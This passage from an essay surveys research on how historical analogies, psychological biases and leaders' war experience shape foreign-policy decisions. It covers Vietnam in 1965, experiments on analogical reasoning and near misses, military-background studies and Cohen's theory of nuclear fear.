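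The Munich analogy passes this test, since Lodge used it behind closed doors a week before Johnson used it in front of reporters. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) also quotes a note Johnson scribbled to himself while considering intervention: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." The note is better evidence than Lodge's remark because Johnson was not trying to persuade anyone else. It contains both a moral judgement and a forecast that Thailand would come next.

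The French comparison appears mainly in private papers, as one would expect, since a government trying to build support for a war in Vietnam would not want to remind voters that France had recently lost one there. The sceptical view that analogies only justify decisions does not easily explain why officials spent time discussing a precedent that was useless as publicity.

Khong also counted how often officials used each analogy, and Korea came first. The count shows that Korea was on their minds, but it is a poor measure of influence. An official may repeat a comparison because it is convenient, or hardly mention one that everyone in the room takes for granted. On 21 July, a simple count would have put Korea ahead of Munich and Dien Bien Phu, although most of the references to Korea were made by or to the man who opposed the war.

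Khong therefore also uses declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, and compares what each analogy implied with the option Johnson chose. The interviews took place long after the events, when the Vietnam War had ended badly and the officials had reputations to protect, so the documents are a useful check on them. Much of his case that the Korean analogy shaped the decision, however, rests on how closely its implications match Johnson's choice, and that depends on how the analogy is interpreted.

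Officials drew different lessons from the Korean War. General Ridgway, chief of staff of the US Army in 1954, took it as a reason to stay out of Vietnam and advised against going to war to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu. Eleven years later, on Khong's account, officials took it as a reason to go in carefully. To show that an analogy predicted a decision, a researcher needs evidence from before the decision of what lesson those particular officials drew from it. Khong finds a good deal of this evidence in their memoranda, but a reader who already knows what they decided can easily pick out the version of Korea that fits.

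### Why officials kept the analogies

Ball had told his colleagues in October 1964 that South Vietnam was not Korea. In a long memorandum to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, he listed the differences:

- The United States had fought in Korea under a clear United Nations mandate, and had nothing similar in Vietnam.
- Many countries had sent troops to Korea.
- South Korea had a stable government, while Saigon's governments kept falling.
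- The South Koreans had been ready to fight for a newly independent country, while the South Vietnamese were tired after twenty years of war.
- The Korean War had begun with an open invasion by a large army. The war in the South had grown slowly out of an insurgency that the North helped.

The last two were the most damaging, because they concerned the causes of the war and South Vietnam's ability to survive it. He did not persuade his colleagues. In February 1965 the State Department published its case against Hanoi, *Aggression from the North*, which described the conflict much as an American official would have described Korea in 1950.

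Khong explains this persistence with cognitive psychology. People store experience in schemas, mental patterns they use to fill gaps in new information. An official with a Korean schema who read that men and weapons were moving south saw a slow invasion. The differences Ball pointed out then looked like variations within the same kind of war. Experiments on how people retrieve past cases, and on how beliefs survive the loss of their original evidence, make his explanation plausible, though they involved much smaller decisions.

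First-hand experience probably strengthened the effect. Rusk was the assistant secretary of state for East Asia when the Korean War began, and he helped make the decision to fight. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French government during its Indochina war and had heard its officials' hopeful forecasts. The evidence available in 1965 favored Ball's comparison, but he may have thought of it for much the same reason Rusk thought of Korea.

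Officials could examine an analogy critically when they wanted to, but they did not examine all of them equally closely. On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson a memorandum on whether France's experience in 1954 was a useful analogy. Bundy found many differences, including that France had been a colonial power trying to restore its rule, with a divided public and unstable governments at home. He thought the Americans were in a much stronger position. The differences he found were real, but most concerned France, whereas Ball's main point was about the Viet Cong and the terrain.

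This suggests a less innocent explanation, that they kept using the Korea and Munich analogies because they liked the policies these supported. Khong's later essay allows for something similar. Mike Mansfield, a senator and old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, without effect. Khong gives three reasons for Munich's special hold on Americans. It flatters their idea of the United States as a power that acts in time. It stands for the importance of keeping promises to allies. And since nobody tried firmness in 1938, anyone who cites Munich can imagine that the policy they prefer would have worked. The first two reasons concern pride and reputation as much as understanding what was happening in Vietnam.

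### Was private talk advocacy too?

Analogies used in private meetings are not necessarily sincere. Lodge and Ball were both trying to persuade Johnson on 21 July, and each had a reason to choose the comparison that would impress him most. The meeting may also have come too late to affect the decision. On 17 July Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, had cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson currently intended to go ahead with the troop plan. The political scientist Larry Berman has argued that the meetings that followed served largely to build agreement on a choice Johnson had already made.

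Johnson presented the decision differently in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, where he recounts further consultations, including a discussion at Camp David on 25 July with McNamara, Clifford and Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the United Nations. Clifford argued against the build-up. Johnson's willingness to hear him suggests that the question was not completely closed, although Johnson may have invited him only to look thorough.

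If Berman is right, Lodge's remark about Munich cannot have caused the decision, though analogies may still have influenced Johnson as he formed his intention before 17 July. In that case, the most quoted scene in this debate is weaker evidence than it appears, and Johnson's scribbled note and the memoranda of 1964 and early 1965 deserve more weight.

An analogy used to persuade people may also change what they believe. Brändström and colleagues give an example from January 2000, when the other fourteen members of the European Union threatened Austria with sanctions if Jörg Haider's far-right party joined its government. Several politicians compared Haider with Hitler, some of them at a Holocaust conference that happened to be held in Stockholm that month. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said that a speech there by Ehud Barak, the Israeli prime minister, had persuaded him to push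 harder for sanctions. If Schröder described his reasons honestly, he learned from a speech that Barak gave as advocacy. The fourteen agreed on the threat over one weekend without formally studying how sanctions had worked before.

The same study acknowledges that it is hard to go further than this. It assumes that if leaders used the past in a crisis, the past had some effect on the outcome, and it calls for later research to test this assumption.

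### Would containment have been enough?

Since the late 1940s American governments had followed a policy of containment, which meant preventing communism from spreading to new countries. This policy offers a simpler explanation than analogies do for Johnson's decision in 1965. South Vietnam was about to fall, the policy required its defence, and Johnson defended it. Rusk argued in these terms on 21 July, without relying on an analogy. He said that if the communist world learned that the United States would not carry out its commitment to the end, he did not know where it would stop.

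Khong answers that containment explains too little. It rules out withdrawal, but three of the other four options on Johnson's list were ways of containing communism, and the remaining one, staying at the present level, was at least an attempt to contain it. Containment does not require a president to bomb in stages or to avoid a war footing. Nor did it always lead to intervention, since Dwight Eisenhower was committed to containing communism in 1954 but let Dien Bien Phu fall.

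This is a good argument, but it does not establish that the Korean analogy produced the limits on the war, which had other possible sources. China had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Johnson was also trying to get a large programme of social legislation through Congress in the summer of 1965, and calling up the reserves would have started a debate about the war that might have wrecked that programme. This concern explains the decision not to call up the reserves at least as well as fear of China does. It explains the restrictions on bombing and the refusal to invade the North less well, and Khong's case for Korea is strongest on those two decisions.

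Gavan Duffy's *Give Structure Its Due* (2002) makes a broader criticism, that Khong overemphasises individuals and neglects the political and international structures around them. Duffy accepts that an explanation of such decisions has to include how people interpret the conditions they face. Khong replied that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain, and had counted perceptions and personalities as "structure". Duffy responded in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* (2003). Both men think that people's interpretations of conditions matter, so much of their disagreement is about how much weight to give individuals and structures.

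The sceptics' favourite alternative explanation, domestic politics, also depends on a precedent. When the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Republicans accused Truman of having lost China, and the accusation damaged his presidency. Johnson, who had watched that quarrel from the Senate, later told the biographer Doris Kearns that it was trivial beside the one that would have followed the loss of Vietnam. If fear of a backlash kept him in the war, he was still reasoning from a past event, though the lesson he took from it was about American voters rather than Vietnam.

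## What do experiments show about judging by past events?

No one can test what a president would have decided in July 1965 if he had never heard of Munich, but psychologists can run a similar test on a small scale. They give comparable groups of people the same problem, change only the reference to the past, and see whether the answers change. These experiments are less realistic than real decisions because the participants are usually students and the crisis is usually invented.

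### Reminders and lessons

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small neighbour. He varied details irrelevant to the decision. In one version refugees fled in boxcars, which recalled the Second World War, and in another in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the boxcar version recommended stronger intervention.

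Gilovich found the same effect in people who made such judgements for a living. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. So inexperience alone does not explain the effect, but the groups were too small to give more than a rough idea of its strength.

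Later researchers used larger samples and a real dispute, and found a much weaker effect. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had some people read that the harsh Versailles treaty of 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and others that appeasement at Munich had. Everyone then read about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in a made-up newspaper article that described the American position as either uncompromising or conciliatory. The researchers asked how likely Iran was to keep to civilian nuclear energy or to pursue weapons, and converted the answers to a scale from −100 (certain of weapons) to +100 (certain of civilian use).

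If people reason from lessons, readers of the Munich text should worry more about a conciliatory America, and readers of the Versailles text should worry more about a harsh one. The first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, roughly fitted this prediction. Versailles readers gave an average score of 7.7 when the Americans were conciliatory and −12.1 when they were harsh, while Munich readers slightly preferred harshness. The second study, with 392 British adults, did not. Conciliation scored about seven points better than harshness among Munich readers and about six points better among Versailles readers, so on average the lesson made almost no difference.

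Across their four studies, Ghilani and colleagues estimated the effect at a tiny 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose to 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current dispute. Gilovich's students may have been so easy to influence because their crisis was imaginary, so they couldn't have known anything about it beforehand. Heads of government usually know far more about a dispute than the public does, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on them, though they may know very little in the first hours of a surprise.

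Analogies also work as persuasion, as the sceptics about Vietnam would expect. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 American adults read about a president's response to a foreign policy problem. When the president justified it with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, so a leader who only wanted to persuade people would not particularly need history.

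### If Saddam is Hitler, who is Bush?

In August 1990 the Iraqi ruler Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, and many Western politicians compared him to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied what else people come to believe when they accept that comparison. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the American-led war against Iraq began, they asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to assume that Saddam was Hitler and then name Second World War counterparts for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush.

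The parallel is awkward for Americans because Bush resembled two earlier leaders. He led the early opposition to the aggressor, as Winston Churchill had, but he was also an American president, like Franklin Roosevelt, whose country entered the earlier war late. Of the 122 students who attempted the task, 42 knew enough history and answered clearly enough to be included in the main analysis. The table shows how many made each choice.

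| Counterpart for Bush | United States of 1991 as wartime United States | United States of 1991 as Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In all, 81 per cent matched Bush to a leader and the United States to that leader's country. This choice then affected how students matched other countries. Of the sixteen who matched the United States to the wartime United States and also found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, eight chose Britain for Saudi Arabia. None of the seven who had matched the United States to Britain made that choice, and most chose France.

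In a second experiment, Spellman and Holyoak gave 76 students one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different leaders and countries. Two histories encouraged students to pair a leader with his own country, such as Churchill with Britain. The other two encouraged a crossed pair, such as Churchill with the United States. Of the 50 students with usable answers, 88 per cent paired a leader with his own country, including most of those who had read a crossed history. Students tended to choose the leader their history had emphasised and then add that leader's country. A speaker can apparently influence how listeners assign the roles by choosing which true facts to tell.

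Spellman and Holyoak explained the pattern with ACME, a computer model that represents each possible match, such as Kuwait with Poland, as a unit in a network. Matches that fit together strengthen each other and rival matches weaken each other, and the program recalculates their strengths until they stop changing. The matches it settled on were always the students' most common or second most common answers. But the researchers had to translate both wars into the model's notation by hand, so the agreement partly depends on their choices about what to include.

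They also wrote that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments cannot support that claim, because the researchers told the students to accept the analogy and did not test whether matching Bush with a different figure changed anyone's view of the war. The results help explain why it is hard to abandon only part of a comparison like Eden's. Anyone who compares an opponent to Hitler also has to decide who resembles Churchill and who resembles Chamberlain, and few politicians want to be compared to Chamberlain.

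### Why the wrong case comes to mind

The researchers in these experiments chose the past event, but a leader in a real crisis has to remember one. People are worse at remembering a relevant case than at comparing two cases already in front of them.

Most of the evidence starts from a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. Weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he divided it among several roads, and told them to use the story as a hint. All ten found the solution, three of them after further prompting. Another ten students read no story, and none of them found it.

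Other students read versions in which the general used an open supply route or dug a tunnel. Seven of the ten who read about the supply route suggested sending the rays through an open passage, such as the oesophagus. Eight of the ten who read about the tunnel suggested an operation or a tube. So students with the same problem proposed different remedies because they had read different precedents. Students given the story of the divided army also offered fewer other ideas than students given no story, an average of 1.1 against 2.0. That difference could have been due to chance, but it suggests that a good analogy may discourage people from looking further.

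Students did much worse when nobody mentioned that the story might help. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, wrote that typically about 10 per cent of students solve the puzzle with no story, 30 per cent after reading the story without a hint, and 75 per cent with a hint. Most of those who could use the story did not think of it without a hint, even though they had just read it. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the comparison and also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

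Holyoak and Koh explained the failure by distinguishing surface similarity, which is likeness in names, places and settings, from structural similarity, which is likeness in causes and relations. They count a difference as structural if it would change the solution. A fortress looks nothing like a tumour, but the solution still works because both can be approached from several sides. If the doctor had only one source of rays, the solution would fail, however similar the stories looked.

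They then tried a precedent that also resembled the new problem on the surface. Twenty-one students had studied the tumour puzzle in their psychology textbook. Three to seven days later, in a different setting, they had to work out how to repair the filament of a light bulb with a laser without breaking the glass. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. Without any hint, 81 per cent proposed several weak beams, against 10 per cent of students whose textbooks left the puzzle out. In a further experiment, surface and structural similarity both affected whether people thought of the earlier case, but structural similarity mattered more once they knew the case was relevant.

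Some psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary life. People asked to argue for a political position produce plenty of analogies with little surface similarity. Others replied that people might be inventing these analogies on the spot instead of remembering them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2015 test that tried to settle the question using films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants argued for a course of action in a situation that paralleled one in a film. Seventy per cent used the film in their argument when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched.

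This helps explain why the Korean analogy was so influential in 1965. An official would notice at once that Vietnam was another divided Asian country, whereas Ball's most damaging objections were about structure. Surface similarity can still be a useful guide, because things that look alike often work alike. The encyclopedia also reports that people get better at remembering structural matches as they gain expertise in a subject. But a president may face only two or three comparable crises in a career, far fewer cases than experts in most subjects see.

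### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how an event turned out, that people could have foreseen it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s. He gave people accounts of obscure events, including fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and told different groups different endings. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none did. They were largely unaware that knowing the ending had influenced them and believed they would have predicted it anyway. By 2012, hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers, and researchers had found it in many countries and among both young and old.

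Fischhoff's essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* applies such findings to history. He warned that people, including professional students of the past, second-guess historical figures unfairly and overestimate how predictable a future event is when they can find a past parallel for it. Lessons like Munich's are especially vulnerable to these errors. Chamberlain had to guess in September 1938 what Hitler would do next, but everyone who has cited the conference since 1939 has known what he did. That knowledge makes Chamberlain's choice look more foolish and the rule against appeasement look more reliable.

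Fischhoff also described a common error people without statistical training make when judging whether concessions encourage aggression. They concentrate on how often concessions led to aggression, but they also need to know how often concessions led to peace, and how often refusals to concede led to each. Thirty-six concessions followed by aggression would seem like overwhelming evidence, but not if another 300 had been followed by peace. Historians and journalists unintentionally make this error worse by writing more about disasters than about quiet years. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so they will overestimate the risk of whatever the books describe most often.

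People can also find a proverb to fit either result. Fischhoff's example is "haste makes waste" and "he who hesitates is lost", which each sound wise alone but give opposite advice. Thatcher counted the second among the lessons of Suez.

A related error, outcome bias, affects how people rate a decision rather than how likely they think its result was. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to participants and varied only who made the decision and whether it succeeded. Participants rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, records a successful replication in 2023. These findings support Jervis's complaint that people learn poorly from success.

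### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version of the story, the manager's decisions led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and quite differently from the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not.

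Feeling safer after escaping disaster can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a launch carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster or a 20 per cent risk. Her overall estimate is 10.5 per cent. After one safe launch, she should lower it slightly, to about 9.5 per cent. But if the launch was safe only by luck, and such close calls are much more common when the risk is 20 per cent, she should raise her estimate.

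Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating did not explain their results. People with near-miss information felt less at risk but did not necessarily think the statistical chance of failure had fallen. This feeling is harder to correct than a wrong estimate, because someone can quote the right probability and still act as though the danger has passed.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they regard a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, an article on natural hazards, Robin Dillon gives the example of a hurricane that weakens before it reaches a city and hurts nobody. Residents may conclude that the city is safe, which she calls a resilient near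 miss. If they learn how the storm nearly caused harm, they are more likely to see a disaster that almost happened, which she calls a vulnerable near miss, and to take precautions. The facts about the next storm may be the same in both cases. The Cuban missile crisis can also be interpreted either way, as evidence that careful leaders can manage a nuclear confrontation or as a war that nearly began by accident.

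People also differ in which interpretation they tend to choose. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores on the questionnaire helped predict responses to a near-miss disaster scenario.

Much of this evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, and from written scenarios. How people behave in real storms is less clear. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina in 1996, where some residents left their homes before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the warning.

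### From students to heads of government

Few of these experiments involved anyone with political power, though some involved professionals. Gilovich's coaches and Dillon and Tinsley's NASA staff made much the same errors as other people. Newswise reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. Professional knowledge evidently does not prevent these errors, although none of these people were deciding whether to go to war.

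Blair and colleagues cite 1994 research showing that reasoning from past cases is particularly common among experts appointed to senior American national security posts. They also cite a 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer, which found that political elites and the public differ less than people commonly assume. These findings make it reasonable to suppose that leaders share the habits seen in students, but they do not measure how strong those habits are in a crisis.

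Past events may influence leaders more or less than they influence students in experiments. A student who reads a page about Munich has no memories of it and no reputation that depends on it. Eden had both, and on Jervis's account the comparison should have influenced him far more as a result. Leaders also feel fear and exhaustion that a questionnaire cannot reproduce. But they have weeks of intelligence reports, specialists to consult and strong reasons to avoid a mistake, while a student loses nothing by giving careless advice about an imaginary country. Experiments also measure the average difference between groups, so even a reliable result cannot show what moved a particular president.

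Students also usually answer alone, whereas Johnson and Kennedy heard their advisers argue. A group might correct a bad analogy, or it might settle on one because its most senior member likes it. Dillon asks which view would prevail in a group if some members took a near miss as a sign of safety and others took it as a sign of danger, but leaves the answer to future research.

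## Does living through war or crisis change what leaders do?

In 2003 French president Jacques Chirac opposed the American invasion of Iraq and said that serving in Algeria had made him especially aware of the risks of such a war. George W. Bush, who ordered the invasion, had served in the National Guard without seeing combat. The contrast suggests that combat makes leaders more cautious, but the two men and their countries differed in many other ways.

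### Soldiers and rebels in office

Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, recorded the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. Some earlier writers thought military service teaches people to see force as a normal solution to political problems. Samuel Huntington and Morris Janowitz, who studied relations between soldiers and civilian governments, thought it makes officers wary of war, since they know the harm it does and their own men will die in it. Horowitz and Stam suggested that both effects exist, with service making force familiar and combat teaching people the harm it does. Leaders who served but never fought should therefore be the most inclined to use force.

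They tested this on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The table gives their estimates of how likely a leader was to start a dispute in a given year, after accounting for the country's power and type of government, the leader's age and recent challenges from other states.

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
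| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel who also served without combat | 24% |

Military service without combat raised the chance by 55 per cent compared with no service, and having been a rebel raised it by 58 per cent compared with never having been one. Leaders who had served without combat were also more likely to start full-scale wars.

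Horowitz and Stam found that combat veterans were no more peaceful than leaders who had never served. They appeared more cautious only when compared with leaders who had served without fighting. These findings depend on statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, veterans started disputes in about 22 per cent of the years studied, against 14 per cent for leaders without service. Most of that gap disappeared once Horowitz and Stam allowed for national power and political institutions.

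One survey followed Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965. By 1982, veterans who had served in Vietnam were more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. But the United States lost the Vietnam War, so the survey cannot separate the effect of being in a war from the effect of losing one.

It is harder to tell how rebellion changes leaders. Rebellion usually fails, often ending in prison or death, so people who choose it are probably unusually willing to take risks beforehand. Success may then convince them that force works. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015), in *The Experiences That Matter I*, attribute the conduct of leaders such as Mao Zedong and Muammar Qaddafi partly to their beliefs about what violence can achieve. The statistics cannot show how much of this belief came from the rebellion.

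### What institutions change

In extreme autocracies and military regimes, leaders who were combat veterans were more likely to start disputes than leaders who had never served. The estimated difference in the yearly chance of starting one was roughly eight percentage points in the autocracies and seven in the military regimes. Horowitz and Stam think this is partly because of how leaders are selected. A military regime often rewards officers who are ready to use violence, and some of them take power in a coup. Civilian politics tends to reject such people. After the Second World War, Americans elected Dwight Eisenhower rather than one of his more aggressive fellow generals, such as Douglas MacArthur.

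The same calculation weakens the main finding for democracies. Service without combat added about fifteen percentage points to the yearly probability of a dispute in extreme autocracies, but only about one point elsewhere, too little to distinguish from chance. Horowitz and Stam use George W. Bush as an example of their most dispute-prone type, but in their own figures the effect seems to come mostly from extreme autocracies.

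### Did the country choose a soldier because it expected a fight?

A country that expects trouble may prefer a leader with a military background. The danger would then explain both the choice of leader and any later dispute, and the leader's experience might have no effect. Horowitz and Stam reply that most countries choose leaders based on economic and domestic issues, usually decades after those leaders joined the military. They also ran several tests.

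One test used the 183 leaders in the data who died in office of natural causes. When a vice-president takes over after such a death, nobody has just picked him to handle a coming crisis. Among successors who took office by the regular procedure, those who had served in the military without seeing combat were again more likely to start disputes. The result also held when the analysis was limited to countries that had been free of disputes for five years, where voters and party bosses had less reason to look for a soldier.

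These tests support the idea that military service matters, but they fit poorly with the idea that combat teaches restraint. In the quiet countries, combat veterans were almost as prone to disputes as leaders who had served without fighting. Among the successors, too, veterans seemed more likely to start disputes than leaders with no service, though that estimate was less certain.

Horowitz and Stam also used outside circumstances, including whether the country had conscription when the leader was young and whether he took power irregularly, to predict which leaders had served in the military. This test treated all military service alike, so it doesn't isolate the effect of combat. Irregular entry is also a doubtful choice, because a man who seized power by force may pick fights abroad for reasons unrelated to military service.

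### Small states after the world wars

Horowitz and Stam studied what individuals had lived through. In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), the American political scientist Dan Reiter asked whether whole countries learn from war in a similar way. He studied how small powers in the twentieth century decided in peacetime whether to ally with a great power or stay neutral. According to the leading theory, states look for allies when others threaten them. Reiter instead expected small powers to repeat whatever had worked in the last world war and abandon whatever had failed.

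He counted neutrality as a failure if an enemy invaded, since neutrality is meant to keep a country out of the war. He judged alliances by comparing the population a country lost in the war with what it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he admitted was crude. He also assumed that the lessons of the latest world war replaced those of earlier ones. That rule kept him from picking whichever event fit his argument, which is a weakness of Jervis's examples.

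Five countries that began both wars as neutrals show the pattern.

| Country | First World War | Between the wars | Second World War | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | German invasion | Allied with France until 1936, then neutral | German invasion | Joined NATO |
| Netherlands | At peace | Neutral | German invasion | Joined NATO |
| Norway | At peace | Neutral | German invasion | Joined NATO |
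| Sweden | At peace | Neutral | At peace | Stayed neutral |
| Switzerland | At peace | Neutral | At peace | Stayed neutral |

Reiter found that a country's experience in the previous world war strongly predicted whether it chose alliance or neutrality. The level of threat had only a marginal effect, perhaps in the opposite direction from the one realism predicted. *Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter 1996) concluded that leaders ignore the level of threat and concentrate on avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes. This slightly overstates the finding, since the model in his article that also included threats fitted the record somewhat better than wartime experience alone.

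One objection is that a small country could join a strong American-led alliance in 1949, whereas no such alliance existed in 1920. Reiter answers that this change might explain why more countries chose alliances after the Second World War, but not why Norway joined and Sweden did not.

Belgium is the clearest case in which past experience of war fails to explain policy. It had learned in 1914 that neutrality would not protect it, and it made a military agreement with France in 1920. In 1936 it returned to neutrality, although no new war had contradicted that lesson. Reiter attributes this mainly to domestic politics. *Belgium Deserts Its Wife*, a historical article on the episode, adds that after German troops returned to the Rhineland, even Belgians who favoured the French connection had little reason to resist the change. The theory that states ally against threats also fails here, because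 the growing danger from Germany should have pushed Belgium closer to France.

Sweden has since become another exception. It joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although neutrality had kept it out of both world wars. An alarming enough threat can apparently outweigh a lesson from success. Another possible explanation is that the Swedes learned from Ukraine's experience, but then the theory needs a rule for when another country's war counts.

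### Fear at the nuclear brink

Michael Cohen, a political scientist, argues that one kind of experience teaches caution very reliably. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, tried to predict how Iran would behave if it built nuclear weapons. His theory covers states that want to change their borders or their position in a region, and it runs as follows:

1. The state acquires nuclear weapons, and its leader expects them to make threats and land grabs safer.
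2. He tries this, and sooner or later causes a nuclear crisis.
3. He comes to believe that nuclear war may be hours or days away, and that his own choices can still affect whether it happens.
4. He associates the fear with the policies that led to it, and avoids similar policies afterwards.

The belief in partial control is essential, because a leader who thinks he can do nothing has no reason to act differently, and one who thinks he has complete control has less to fear. Cohen therefore warned the United States against deliberately frightening a new nuclear power. If the new power's leader thought the Americans were about to overthrow him, he might conclude that he had lost control, and would then be most likely to use his nuclear weapons.

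Jervis argued that people learn most from events they take part in. Cohen goes further, claiming that no amount of reading about nuclear crises can have the same effect as living through one. His best-known case is Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, but he finds the same pattern in China and Pakistan.

In March 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Afterward, Mao began to fear nuclear retaliation. By the time a Soviet delegation flew to Beijing in October, most of China's leaders had left the capital and its missile forces were on their highest alert. The talks passed safely, and the two governments agreed on ways to prevent further clashes. Cohen finds no later Chinese use of force against Soviet or Russian positions.

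Pakistan, a nuclear power since 1990 by Cohen's dating, backed an insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir and fought India in the Kargil War of 1999. In May 2002, after insurgents killed about 30 people at an army camp in Jammu, India threatened to invade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, responded with missile tests and nuclear threats, but Cohen reports that by the end of the month Musharraf "hardly slept". Musharraf later turned to secret talks over Kashmir. Yearly deaths there fell from more than 4,500 in 2001 to almost their pre-1990 level by 2012.

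### What the fear experiments support

Much of the psychology comes from *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001), which found that fearful people made gloomier forecasts and safer choices, while angry people made more hopeful forecasts and took more risks. In one study, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in fighting a disease. In others, they estimated their chances of experiencing good and bad life events. The effects of fear and anger differed most when it was unclear how much people could predict or control an event, which probably comes closest to Cohen's condition of partial control. Most of the studies compared people who were fearful or angry by temperament, but in the last one the researchers induced the emotions and found the same pattern.

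The experiments do not fully match Cohen's theory. Lerner and Keltner's framework treats fear as coming with a sense of low control, whereas Cohen's leader must be terrified and still believe that his decisions matter. Someone in a crisis can feel terror and hold that belief, but the experiments did not reproduce the combination.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans online, using methods fixed in advance. Fearful people were again more pessimistic about their chances, but they found no reliable link between fear and choosing the safer option in the disease problem. This second result matters most for Cohen, whose argument requires frightened leaders to choose differently as well as expect worse. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study that induced fear, so they tested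 temperament rather than the effect of a frightening episode. Chambers (2024) took much the same view of an earlier version of the study, titling the editorial verdict *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

The wider literature gives more support to a link between fear and caution. In *The influence of fear on risk taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants and found that fear went with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was 0.22, which would account for about 5 per cent of the differences between people. In studies that induced fear, it was about 0.15, or roughly 2 per cent. Wake and colleagues found that results varied widely, for reasons they could not fully explain, and that in some studies fear went with more risk-taking.

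In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012) had people write about something that made them afraid or angry and then bet real money. Fearful people took fewer risks than angry people when the outcome depended on a lottery, but more when it depended on what another person might do. When the researchers offered those same payoffs as a lottery, fearful people again took fewer risks. A nuclear crisis mostly involves risk from another person's choices, since each leader is guessing what the other will do.

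This experiment is still only loosely comparable to politics, because the fear had nothing to do with the bet. Laboratory studies like these also measure choices minutes after the emotion, while Cohen's argument depends on the effect lasting for years. He may be right to claim that fear affects world leaders much more strongly than students, but none of these experiments measured that difference.

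### Other reasons to back down

Since the experiments give only modest support, Cohen's theory depends heavily on his cases. He considers several other explanations for them.

Cohen rejects the most obvious explanation for why the challenges stopped, that the military balance changed and made more of them impossible. He argues that the balance hardly changed at that time. Indian defences, for example, could not have prevented every new incursion into the mountains of Kashmir. Nor does he think that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious simply by existing, because these leaders had them both when they were reckless and after they became careful.

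He also doubts that rivalry at home explains the change, since Khrushchev and Mao were at the height of their power when they took their greatest risks. This reply is weaker, because a secure ruler may still want a foreign quarrel for domestic reasons, perhaps to rally the public, and may later stop needing one.

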